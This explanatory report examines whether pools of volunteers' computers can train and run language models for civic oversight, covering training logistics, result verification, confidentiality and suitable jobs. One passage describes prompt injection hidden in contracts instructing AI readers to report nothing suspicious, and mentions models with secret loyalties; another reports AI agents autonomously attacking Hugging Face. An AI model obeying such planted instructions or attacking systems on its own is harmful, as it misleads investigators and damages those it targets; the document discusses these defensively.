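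*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect ran this loop with outside contributors. The company started from QwQ-32B, Alibaba's open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the number of contributing machines at more than 800. In each round, these machines generated 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 maths and coding problems, while a central cluster did the training. Generation took more than four times as much computing as training.

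| Stage of one round | Target of up to 4,000 tokens | Target of up to 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out the weights | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Collecting enough checked attempts | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Training | 22 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Total if done one after another | 58 minutes | 64 minutes |

The project avoided most of the waiting by overlapping the stages. Contributors kept generating attempts with older weights while the trainer worked and the new weights were being sent. In the run with shorter answers, the next batch was usually ready when the trainer needed it, so a round took little more than the 22 minutes spent on training. Extra contributors couldn't have shortened the rounds much further, but they could have allowed more attempts per round or harder problems.

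The model improved only slightly. Its scores on four maths, coding and science tests rose by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points, and its score for following instructions fell by 1.9. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. The run is good evidence that the logistics work, but it does little to show that a pool can make a strong model much better. Prime Intellect trained the model's successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster, according to Epoch AI.

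### How old an attempt can be

When the stages overlap, the trainer updates the model using attempts that an older version wrote. These attempts don't quite match what the current model would write, so each update is slightly wrong. The error grows as the model moves further from the older version.

A short delay seems to do little harm. INTELLECT-2 trained on attempts that were two rounds old. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that delays of up to four rounds did not visibly change how fast the model improved.

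*DORA* (2026) compares the accuracy of fresh attempts with that of attempts by a model one version older. The fresh ones were right 58.9% of the time and the older ones 55.6%, but the gap vanished among problems of equal difficulty. The older attempts were more often at hard problems, which need long attempts that are more likely to be unfinished when new weights arrive. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) instead measured directly how much models learn, and found that allowing older attempts slowed early progress.

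Longer delays can ruin a run. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) gives an example in which training collapsed with attempts ten steps old. However, there is no single age limit, as Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, show. They trained two small Llama models on maths problems, varying the number of updates between deliveries of new weights and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Both models gave the same results:

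| Updates between deliveries | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | collapsed | collapsed | stable | stable |
| 16 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | stable |
| 32 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| Updates before collapse | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

The runs were stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and they collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. A pool with slow connections can therefore use older attempts if it also lowers the learning rate. Some runs improved for a while before collapsing, so early progress doesn't prove that the settings are safe.

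These limits apply to plain GRPO without protection against old attempts. INTELLECT-2 made eight updates per round at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, so its attempts were at least 16 updates old. The product of age and learning rate was therefore about 5 × 10⁻⁶ or more, which is above the limit for the Llama models. Jaghouar and colleagues had added safeguards after their test runs collapsed, including a cap on how strongly one token in a bad attempt can change the weights.

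### Getting new weights to home machines

Even at 10,000 tokens each, the 4,096 attempts in a round come to only about 160 MB of text. The weights of INTELLECT-2 took up 62 GB, and every contributor had to download them again in each round. The download took 14 minutes on average, which corresponds to about 590 Mbit/s. On a home connection of 100 Mbit/s it would take 83 minutes, or nearly four rounds of training, and the weights wouldn't fit in a gaming card's memory anyway.

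Repeated downloads also remove the traffic advantage that language models have in other jobs. If 800 machines shared a round equally, each would write about five attempts and perform about 53,000 operations per byte downloaded, which is below the roughly 200,000 needed to break even at wholesale internet prices.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found a way to shrink the downloads. The trainer keeps precise weights, but the generating machines use 16-bit copies, and rounding usually erases a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 must change by roughly 0.00008 before its copy changes, but a typical reinforcement learning update moves it by about 0.000003. About 99% of the copied weights therefore stay the same after each update and don't need to be downloaded again.

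One program sends only the weights that have changed, and the receiving machine still ends up with an exact copy of the updated model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut the download from 14 GB to 140 MB, or from 19 minutes to 11 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. The measurements covered models of up to 7 billion parameters. If the reduction is similar at 32 billion, a home machine that has downloaded the full model once could receive each round's changes in a minute or two.

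### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. In the ordinary method, each machine processes different text and calculates a gradient, a list of the best direction of change for each parameter. All the machines then average their gradients and update the weights before continuing. Every machine takes part in this exchange, whereas in reinforcement learning only the training machines do.

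Home connections are far too slow for this kind of training. Epoch AI calculates that with uploads of 60 Mbit/s, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take about eight days. Training it would need 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method from 2023, reduces how often the members of the pool exchange data. Each member holds a copy of the model and updates it many times on its own text. The members then average their total changes, apply the average to the shared weights, and start again from the result. With 500 local updates between exchanges, traffic falls by a factor of 500 and quality drops only slightly. Quality drops further as members are added, because their copies drift apart. Epoch AI estimates that going from one member to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. By a simple extrapolation,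 10,000 members would need six times as much compute as a central cluster for the same result.

Members can also compress what they exchange. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Members kept the unsent remainder and added it to their next changes. With 30 local updates per exchange, the total reduction was more than 4,000-fold.

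Covenant-72B appears to be the largest dispersed pretraining run so far, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. An average of 17 members contributed to each round, and each was expected to have at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre cards. They computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged changes to the model for 70 seconds. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, needed 8.3 minutes for each exchange. Covenant-72B's 70-second exchange may depend on faster internet connections than most homes have. Lidin and colleagues give an upload limit of 110 Mbit/s per node, but at that speed the compressed changes, about 2 GB, would take 143 seconds to upload.

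Covenant-72B scored about the same as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, on several standard tests. Its training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, counting six per parameter per token. In December 2025, before the run was finished, Epoch AI estimated that the largest dispersed runs used about a thousandth of the computing behind frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B is within the range Epoch AI gave for those runs, and the computing used for frontier training had been growing fivefold a year, so the gap has probably widened.

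A pool of gaming PCs can do some pretraining. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards. They split the model into a pipeline of seven stages and compressed the data sent between stages about a hundredfold. Machines that held the same stage averaged a small part of their weights in the background. Members joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the pool processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a central H100 cluster. The run used about 2.6 × 10²² operations, a twentieth as many as training Covenant-72B did.

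### What a pool can improve by itself

A pool can make training data and generate attempts without a large company's help if it already has a good open model. For example, a group of newspapers could take 5,000 procurement pages from which reporters had already extracted the payments. Volunteers' machines would attempt the same extraction many times, and a program would compare the results with the reporters' entries. The group would still need a training machine with far more memory than a gaming PC. At $2.35 an hour per card, renting a server with eight H100s for two weeks would cost about $6,300.

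Like a search among many attempts, this method works only as well as its checker. Further rounds of training may also be harder. QwQ-32B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, was less stable in training than a similar model that had not, and Jaghouar and colleagues suspect the earlier training was the cause.

Making a competitive base model is much harder. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens of text, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 had, would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take about ten years at the speed of the Agora run. Covenant-72B's members, whose own run would have taken about 80 days at the reported pace, could do it in a little over a year. By then the model would probably be well behind newer ones, and it would still need reinforcement learning.

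Larger pools could narrow the gap between dispersed training and the largest training runs. Epoch AI calculates that a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. But it doesn't expect dispersed training to catch up with the largest runs this decade. Until dispersed training catches up, the best models that a pool can improve will be the ones that large developers choose to release.

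## Wrong answers, lost jobs and confidential material

An organiser who sends tasks to volunteers can't see what happens on their machines. A machine may go offline halfway through a task, return a wrong answer, or keep a copy of the documents it receives. When the tasks are independent, a failure in one doesn't spoil the others, but the organiser still has to detect it.

### Lost and slow tasks

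Suppose that 1,000 machines each take one ten-minute task, and that each task has a 1% chance of stalling because the owner switches off the computer. The chance that no task stalls is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004,

so at least one almost certainly does, and ten do on average. After ten minutes the pool has about 99% of the results, but a job that needs all of them has to wait for the last few.

The volunteer-computing program BOINC, like Folding@home, sends a task to another machine if no result arrives by the deadline. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, suggests deadlines of a few weeks for jobs that aren't urgent. A short deadline doesn't always bring results sooner, because fewer machines are fast enough to meet it. The organiser can also have the server send out extra copies of a task from the start.

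In the example, with a deadline of one hour, each of these methods has about a 90% chance of finishing in the time shown:

| Method | Extra work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the deadline, then reissue missing tasks | 1% | 70 minutes |
| Copy missing tasks as soon as other machines are free | 1% | 20 minutes |
| Send every task to two machines at once | 100% | 10 minutes, with 2,000 machines |

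Copying only the missing tasks is usually the best choice, since the machines that run the copies would otherwise be idle.

Differences in speed between devices also cause delays. Anderson notes that a task that takes five minutes on one device could take a week on another. BOINC therefore lets projects make tasks of different sizes and sends the larger ones to faster machines, aiming for each task to take about an hour.

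A long chain of reasoning or an agent run is harder to replace, because a stall near the end can waste hours. But a language model's progress is mostly the text it has generated, so if the machine uploads that text every few minutes, another machine can read it and continue after a short delay. For an agent run, the organiser also needs copies of any files the agent has changed.

### Redundancy and quorums

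BOINC's designers assumed that everything except the project's own servers might be unreliable or even malicious, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013). The standard defence is to run each task on two unrelated machines. If the results agree, the server accepts them. If they don't, it sends the task to more machines until enough results agree (a quorum).

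Suppose that a share q of the machines belongs to people who have agreed to return the same false answer. With two machines per task and a third to settle disagreements, the pool accepts the false answer with probability

3q² − 2q³.

For q = 5%, the error rate is 0.7%, compared with 5% when each task runs once. The average task needs 2.1 runs, so the pool loses more than half its throughput.

BOINC can recover most of that loss by counting each machine's consecutive correct results. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates that machine's tasks less and less often. Anderson says this keeps the error rate low even with malicious volunteers. A low average error rate may not be enough for an investigation, though, because someone could return thousands of correct results until the server rarely duplicates their tasks, and then falsify the one page that names a minister.

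A quorum is also a weak check when most answers are the same. If few pages mention a payment, a machine that reports "no payment" without reading the page will nearly always match one that reads it. Anderson describes the same problem in searches for prime numbers, and suggests requiring extra output that depends on intermediate steps of the calculation. For documents, the organiser could ask for a short summary of every page, or mix in test pages that contain known payments. If one page in 100 is a test, a machine that never reads has a 95% chance of failing at least one test within 300 pages.

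### Why honest machines disagree

Comparing two results is simple when honest machines produce identical files, but honest machines running the same language model often don't. Computers round numbers after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the graphics card, the software and how many other requests are in the batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests can also affect which experts process a token. The rounding difference is usually too small to matter, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model outputs, and therefore the rest of the answer.

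*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always picked the most likely token. Random sampling adds more variation unless both machines use the same seed.

In their own tests with a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched between machines given the same preceding text. But if each token matched independently 98% of the time, two 50-token answers would be identical only about 36% of the time, and two 500-token answers almost never.

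A pool can get round this in several ways. It can send both copies of a task to machines with the same graphics card and software, as BOINC does for numerically sensitive physical simulations. Karvonen and colleagues mention software that makes results independent of the batch, which gives exact matches if the hardware and program are also the same. The organiser can also compare the content of two answers and ignore the wording. If both machines extract a date, a payee and a sum, a short program can convert "1.2 million euros" and "€1,200,000" to the same number before comparing them. Comparing content works poorly for summaries and legal arguments.

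### Checking which model ran

A volunteer might run a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the organiser asked for, by mistake or to save time. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe a way to detect this from a small fingerprint of the model's internal state:

1. While it writes, the volunteer's machine records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden state, once every 32 tokens. It compresses each record to 258 bytes.
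2. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the model, which processes all the tokens at once.
3. The checker compares its largest values with the recorded ones, allowing for small rounding differences.

The method rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in rough size. In honest runs with different graphics cards and software, at most 28 differed. When Ong and colleagues secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos, at least 67 did. Their tests produced no false alarms or missed cases, but they had chosen the limits after looking at the same kind of error data, so this result somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. The method could barely distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit computation.

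Jaghouar and colleagues used TOPLOC to check contributors in the INTELLECT-2 training run. They say a check can be up to 100 times faster than writing the answer, but this applies to long answers. When a machine reads a 600-token page and writes 50 tokens, the checker has to read all 650, which takes nearly as long as the original task. A pool that reads documents therefore has to limit its checks to a random sample.

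Karvonen and colleagues developed two further methods. Token-DiFR needs no fingerprint. The organiser fixes the random seed in advance, and the checker measures how far each token is from the one its own copy of the model would have picked. Token-DiFR distinguished a four-bit model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a KV cache stored at eight bits. Activation-DiFR compares compressed hidden states and needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit model, with 25 to 75% less extra data than TOPLOC. All the reference models ran at 16 bits, so the tests don't cover a pool where honest members run four-bit models and the organiser needs to detect heavier compression.

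TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR also can't show that the model wrote a text, only that it processed it. This limitation matters more to an investigation than to a company buying computing. A volunteer who wants to protect an official could write "no payments on this page" by hand, run the correct model over it, and return a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR is better at catching this, because the checker's copy of the model would have produced different words. But it averages over many tokens, so one altered figure in a long answer might still pass.

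The checks have to be unpredictable. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, select answers with a public random number that appears only after the machines have submitted their results. If the organiser checks 1% of answers, a machine that fakes 300 of them has a 95% chance of being caught, while a machine that fakes one has a 1% chance. Honest machines will also sometimes fail a check. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Karvonen and colleagues used for their comparisons, checking 1,000 honest machines once each would flag about ten, so the organiser should retest a machine before excluding it.

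### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a computation without repeating it or holding the model's weights. Solberg (2026) built Sable for open-weight models. It proves every step of a model's answer exactly. On a workstation graphics card, the proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. Checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core.

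Making the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For the same effort, a pool could run the task on 40 other machines and compare the answers. The proof also covers only a version of the model that uses whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers. That version picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

Proving only part of the computation takes less work. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and proved five of them, two fixed and three chosen at random. This took 21 minutes on a computer with 2 TB of memory. If one of the other 161 chunks had been false, the chance of picking it would have been 3/161, or about 1.9%.

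Proofs are more useful for checking a company that won't release its weights, because the checker can't rerun the model. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and has proved runs of a 400-billion-parameter model, though each proof normally checks only one token. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes proofs of unmodified inference. But with the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass.

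### Documents that mislead an honest machine

All these methods check the computation, but a correct computation can still give a wrong answer. Someone who expects an investigation could use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a contract for any AI reading it to report nothing suspicious. If the model follows the instruction, every honest machine returns the same wrong answer, the quorum accepts it, and the fingerprint or proof is valid. The same happens if the model has a secret loyalty or is bad at the task.

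Running more copies of the same model doesn't help here. Running a different model on some of the pages might help, and so might searching the text for phrases addressed to an AI. Reporters should also read a random sample of the pages the model dismissed, because a successful injection makes a page look uninteresting.

Agents have a related weakness, because they rely on what their tools return. A volunteer could run the right model but give it a forged entry from a company register. Song states that the proofs do not cover whether tool outputs are true. The organiser can fetch such records directly and compare them with the volunteer's.

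### Confidential material

A volunteer's machine can't run a model on a page unless the page's tokens are in its memory in readable form. Whoever controls the machine can then copy the page, even if it was encrypted in transit or on disk, because the machine needs the key before it can start. Lin and Zhang accept this and send outside machines only jobs whose owners have agreed to let strangers read them.

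Redaction removes names and other identifying details before the pages leave the organiser's computer. But a program may miss a nickname, and a date plus a job title can be enough to identify a source. A trusted machine also has to process every page first, so this saves work only if redaction takes much less computing than the analysis. If the program replaces each name with a fixed code, the pool can still match people across documents, but a disloyal volunteer can match them too.

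Splitting a collection limits how much any one member sees. If 10 million pages are divided among 1,000 machines, each machine gets 10,000. A single page may still expose a source, and running every task twice for redundancy doubles the number of pages each member sees. Splitting a model between machines doesn't keep the text confidential either, because the hidden states passed between them still contain information about it.

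A trusted local group keeps everything on machines that its members control. Ten office computers would take about three and a half days to read the 10 million pages that 1,000 machines read in 50 minutes. Many confidential files are far smaller, though. One office computer could read 20,000 pages in an hour and 40 minutes, so sealed evidence often doesn't need a pool.

A hardware enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. The chip can also sign a statement of which software is running, which helps show that the right model ran. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss of throughput on H100 cards, and less with larger batches and longer inputs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work at Confidential.ai, found a loss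 of 1 to 3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration, but 30 to 40% with standard software. Most of the loss comes from moving data in and out of the protected area (*EnclaveX*, 2026).

Speed is therefore a minor obstacle for enclaves. However, the tests used data-centre cards, which few volunteers own, and users have to trust the chip maker's keys and software. A volunteer at home can also search the hardware for flaws, unsupervised and with no time limit.

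In fully homomorphic encryption, a machine computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes Themis, a system 4.51 times as fast as an earlier one. The earlier system took 1,652 seconds for one pass over 128 tokens on an H100, so Themis needs about six minutes. An unencrypted pass should take about five milliseconds, which makes Themis roughly 70,000 times slower. If the time grows in proportion to length, Themis would take almost half an hour to process a 600-token page and produce the first token of output.

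A pool can't easily divide a single encrypted pass. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Cerium, was slower on eight RTX 5090 cards than on four, because the links between them carried only 63 GB per second. A home connection of 100 Mbit/s is about 5,000 times slower. Multi-party computation, in which several machines each hold fragments of the data that look meaningless, also needs frequent exchanges, so it would be slow over home connections, as tensor parallelism is.

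| Method | What volunteers can read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Everything the program leaves in | A first pass on a trusted machine |
| Splitting the collection | Their own share | Little, but some context is lost |
| Trusted local group | Nothing | Fewer machines |
| Hardware enclave | Nothing, if the hardware is secure | 1 to 8%, or 30 to 40% if badly configured |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nothing | About 70,000 times slower |

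### Which jobs still suit a pool

The most suitable work for a pool is extracting information from public documents when the answers can be checked. If a volunteer's machine reports a payment in a published contract, an ordinary program can confirm that the name and sum appear on the cited page. The organiser then needs to repeat the job on other machines mainly to catch missed payments. Tests of an open model on invented applications are almost as suitable, because they contain no secrets and the organiser can rerun a sample on trusted hardware.

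Work on public documents is harder to spread over dispersed computers when the answer is a judgement, such as whether a contract's terms were unusually generous. Two machines that are working correctly may give different answers, so a person has to read more of the results. Leaked files are unsuitable even when the answers are easy to check, because checking them cannot undo a leak. Sealed court evidence is the least suitable, since sending even one page to a volunteer may break the court's order. A lawyer with such evidence should use a trusted local machine, even if that means a smaller model or a longer wait.

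## Which uses of AI as a check on power fall on each side

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI could seize power without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup normally needs. Among other remedies, they suggested giving several independent bodies access to the same capabilities so that each could check the others. Other writers have proposed narrower uses, and some organisations already have working projects. These proposals and projects mostly assume that the user has somewhere to run the model, so they don't address whether volunteers' computers could do the work.

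### Proposals and working projects

Of these uses, reading public records has the longest history. *Rewiring Democracy* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes Rosie, a program that Brazilian volunteers built in 2016 to examine the expense claims of every member of Congress. It picked out odd claims among millions, such as a $2,000 lunch, and people checked them before reporting them. At first, such projects could use only data already in tables, which local governments seldom publish. *From Data Deserts to AI Oceans* (2024), published by the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), an American foundation, explains how language models are removing that restriction. Open Knowledge Brasil, which took over Rosie, now collects the official gazettes of 469 municipalities, where a third of Brazilians live, in a project called Querido Diário ("Dear Diary"). NED's *Leveraging AI for Democracy Report*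 (2024) recommends AI to anticorruption monitors and investigative journalists who search large amounts of data with few staff.

Other projects monitor legislators. CalMatters (2024), a non-profit news organisation in California, runs Digital Democracy, a public database on the state government. *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes a newer feature that searches the data for anomalies, such as a legislator whose change of position is linked to a large campaign contribution. Journalists receive the results as tips.

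Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes a program that compares public bodies' claims about their spending and performance with published budgets and statistics. It also proposes a tool for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government departments, to check whether officials had good reason to withhold documents from the public. Two further sketches are "charter tech", which searches constitutions and other rules for ways to abuse them, and AI delegates that negotiate on people's behalf.

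Some proposals aim to help official overseers. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promises $5 million in training, technical support and credits to government oversight bodies, and tools for examining the records behind AI-assisted decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that Congress needs independent technical analysis of the AI systems that agencies use, and calls the necessary investment modest. For individuals, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) proposes personal assistants that help people act in line with their long-term interests.

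Other possible checks include the tests for secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger suggested, searches like those at Bun for software flaws, and software that looks through footage for evidence. The Syrian Archive, which preserves videos of the war in Syria, has worked with a project called VFRAME on software that finds cluster munitions in the footage.

| Use | One unit of work | Dependence | Deadline | Model needed | Confidentiality | Suits a pool? |
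|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public records | A page | None until merging | Weeks | Small | None | Yes |
| Watching procurement and legislation | A notice, bill or vote | None | Days | Small | None | Yes |
| Checking official claims | A claim | A few steps each | Weeks | Small or medium | None | Yes |
| Testing open models | A conversation | None between conversations | Weeks | The tested model, plus a strong auditor | Usually low | Yes |
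| Searching shared software for flaws | A file | None between files | Weeks | Medium or large | High until the flaw is fixed | Yes, with care |
| Sifting images and video | A clip | None | Weeks | Medium, able to read images | High if witnesses appear | Yes, for public footage |
| Reading leaks | A page | None until merging | Weeks | Small | High | Trusted machines only |
| Reviewing withheld documents | A document | None | Weeks | Small or medium | Very high | No |
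| Personal assistance | A reply | Each reply follows the last | Seconds | Varies | High | Partly |
| Defending a network during an attack | A decision | Each depends on the last | Minutes | Large | High | No |
| Advice in a negotiation or crisis | An offer or decision | Each depends on the last | Minutes to days | Large | High | No |
| One long research or legal argument | A step | Each depends on the last | Days | Large | Often high | No |
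| Frontier pretraining | An update to the weights | Each depends on the last | Months | Largest | Low | No |

### Jobs that spread well

The jobs that divide most easily may not need many machines. Suppose each municipality in Querido Diário publishes 250 gazettes a year, each with 30 pages of 600 tokens. That comes to 2.1 billion tokens a year, which one gaming PC could process in 12 days at 2,000 tokens per second. If all 5,500 or so Brazilian municipalities published as much, one PC could still keep up, taking 143 days to process each year's gazettes. A pool of PCs becomes useful for the back catalogue, because ten years of gazettes from every municipality would take one PC almost four years and 1,000 PCs about a day and a half.

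Video involves more traffic, at about 2 GB for an hour of compressed footage. If a 27-billion-parameter model processes one picture from each second of footage, at 500 tokens each, it performs about 5 × 10⁷ operations per byte of video. This is far above the break-even point at wholesale internet prices, but slightly below the one at Amazon's prices. Sending only those pictures, at 100 KB each, cuts the traffic to less than a fifth and raises the number of operations per byte above both break-even points. At the usual reading speed, 1,000 machines could process 10,000 hours of footage in two and a half hours. Small models may still miss things, as Glenn's did with sound recordings of damaged cars.

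Searching for software flaws carries an unusual risk because, even though the source code is public, the volunteer whose machine finds a flaw knows about it before the developers do and could exploit or sell it. The organiser can have trusted members search the most sensitive programs, or send each file to several volunteers so that an honest one is likely to report the flaw too. Neither precaution stops a dishonest volunteer from using the flaw before the developers fix it.

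### Defending a network during an attack

In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most public copies of open-weight models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) calls the attack fully autonomous, meaning that AI agents carried it out without human direction. In August, OpenAI reported that the agents were probably its own.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff first sent the attack logs to leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own hardware, and no passwords from the logs left the company. By their own estimate, they finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. According to SC Media, AI agents analysed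 more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

Part of this job is easy to divide among computers, because a model can label most log entries separately. One gaming PC could read all 17,000 actions in 71 minutes if each took 500 tokens. Decisions about how to respond are harder to divide, because closing one route changes what the attacker does next. GLM-5.2 takes up about 400 GB at four bits, so a pool would have to split it over at least 13 gaming cards with 32 GB each. With 50 ms between machines, network delay alone would add 0.65 seconds per token, or about 22 minutes for a decision that takes 2,000 tokens of reasoning. A server that writes 28 tokens per second, the speed Wang, Hou and colleagues reported for a model of similar size, would take 71 seconds to reach the same decision.

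A pool would also have had to send stolen passwords to volunteers' homes while the attack was still going on. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. A small organisation might have to make do with a model that fits on one card. Qwen 3.8 27B nearly matched GLM-5.2 on a general index, but that is weak evidence of how well it would analyse an attack.

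### Negotiations and crises

In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate that learns what the party wants. The delegates bargain through a neutral mediator and return with a proposal or a question. Each offer depends on the reply to the previous one, so extra machines can't speed up the rounds. The delegate also has to store the lowest offer its side would accept. If the delegate ran on a volunteer's machine, the other side could join the pool and read that limit. Forethought thinks high-stakes versions will have to wait for better security than is possible today.

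Preparation for a negotiation or crisis is easier to divide among computers. Charter tech would look for ways to abuse a set of rules and suggest safer wording. Suppose a country's laws contain 200 emergency provisions, and a civil-liberties group wants to try 50 tactics against each, with 20 simulated runs per pair. If each of those 200,000 runs takes ten minutes and a machine handles six at once, 1,000 machines would finish in about five and a half hours. The laws are public, so volunteers can read them.

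The hard part is knowing whether the simulations predict what people would do. Forethought suggests comparing their predictions with what happened in groups that often change their rules, such as open-source projects. It also warns that someone planning a coup could use the same tool to find weaknesses, but thinks wide access would reduce this danger because others could find and fix those weaknesses too.

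### Personal assistance

A pool can serve many people at once, and each gets quick answers if the model fits on one machine. Wahl.chat, which students in Munich built to answer voters' questions about German parties, had more than 150,000 users in its first four months, or about 1,250 a day. If each user asked for ten answers of 300 tokens, one RTX 5090 could generate a day's answers in 40 minutes at its top speed for short requests. Each answer would take about five seconds. Even on a day with 20 times as many users, a few cards would be enough.

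For private matters, the best machine is usually the user's own. A tenant who runs an assistant on their own computer can get help against a landlord without showing the letters to a stranger, and nobody else can switch the assistant off. Larger models are harder to run this way. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that even researchers may lack the computing power to use a demanding model whose weights are public, and most tenants have less computing power than researchers do.

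Accuracy may be a bigger problem than computing power. According to Schneier and Sanders, German researchers who studied such voting tools before the 2025 election found that the tools were biased and gave made-up answers. A newspaper can have a reporter check a model's output before printing it, but a voter who asks a question the night before an election probably won't check the answer.

### An illustration: a leak about procurement fraud

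The following case is invented. Someone leaks two million pages from a ministry's procurement department to five newspapers. The papers have 20 office computers with recent gaming cards. Each computer reads 2,000 tokens per second and writes 1,000 when it handles many short requests. A thousand volunteers with similar machines have also offered to help.

1. The model extracts names, dates and sums from every leaked page. Some pages could identify the source, so the papers use only their own computers.
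2. The volunteers' machines do the same with ten million pages of published contracts and company records.
3. The office computers match 30,000 names from the leak with 200,000 from the public records. That makes six billion pairs, of which a spelling check rules out 99.9%. The model compares the remaining six million. Volunteers can't help here, because the pairs contain names from the leak.
4. For each of 5,000 tenders, the model reads about 40 pages of bids and looks for signs of collusion, such as the same spelling mistake in two rival offers.
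5. Reporters and the model build an account of who arranged the fraud and how the money moved. Each question depends on the answer to the last, so this takes ten rounds of long reasoning.
6. Separate agents take the 300 factual claims in the draft and look for an innocent explanation or a contradicting document for each.
7. The reporters read the 2,000 most suspicious pages at two minutes each, and check the 300 claims at half an hour each.

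| Step | Does it spread? | Where it runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the leak | Yes | 20 office computers | 10 hours |
| Read public records | Yes | 1,000 volunteers' machines | 1 hour |
| Match names | Yes | 20 office computers | 2 hours |
| Compare bids | Yes | 20 office computers | 1 hour |
| Build the account | No | One fast machine | 11 hours at 50 tokens per second, 33 minutes at 1,000 |
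| Challenge the claims | Yes | 20 office computers | 15 minutes |
| Check pages and claims | Among reporters | Five reporters | 43 working hours each |

Most of the steps can be spread over many computers, but adding machines would shorten the investigation only a little. Ten times as many office computers would save about 12 hours, while ten more reporters would save about 29 working hours. The reporters also have to give the ministry time to reply before publication. If its reply overturns a central claim, they have to return to building the account and then check whatever changed.

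The volunteers' computers are useful but not essential, since the newspapers' office computers could read the public records in about two days. The volunteers' computers would matter more if there were a hundred times as many records, or if the newspapers had only one computer.

### The stronger side can run the same jobs

A government can run all of these jobs too, and on more machines. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, points out that the American executive has more responsibilities than Congress or the courts, and so more opportunities to use AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that, under a recent executive order, some parts of the US government will have access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. ARI's *Future proofing governance in the age of AGI* warns that governments could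 use AI to assess an almost limitless amount of surveillance data. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

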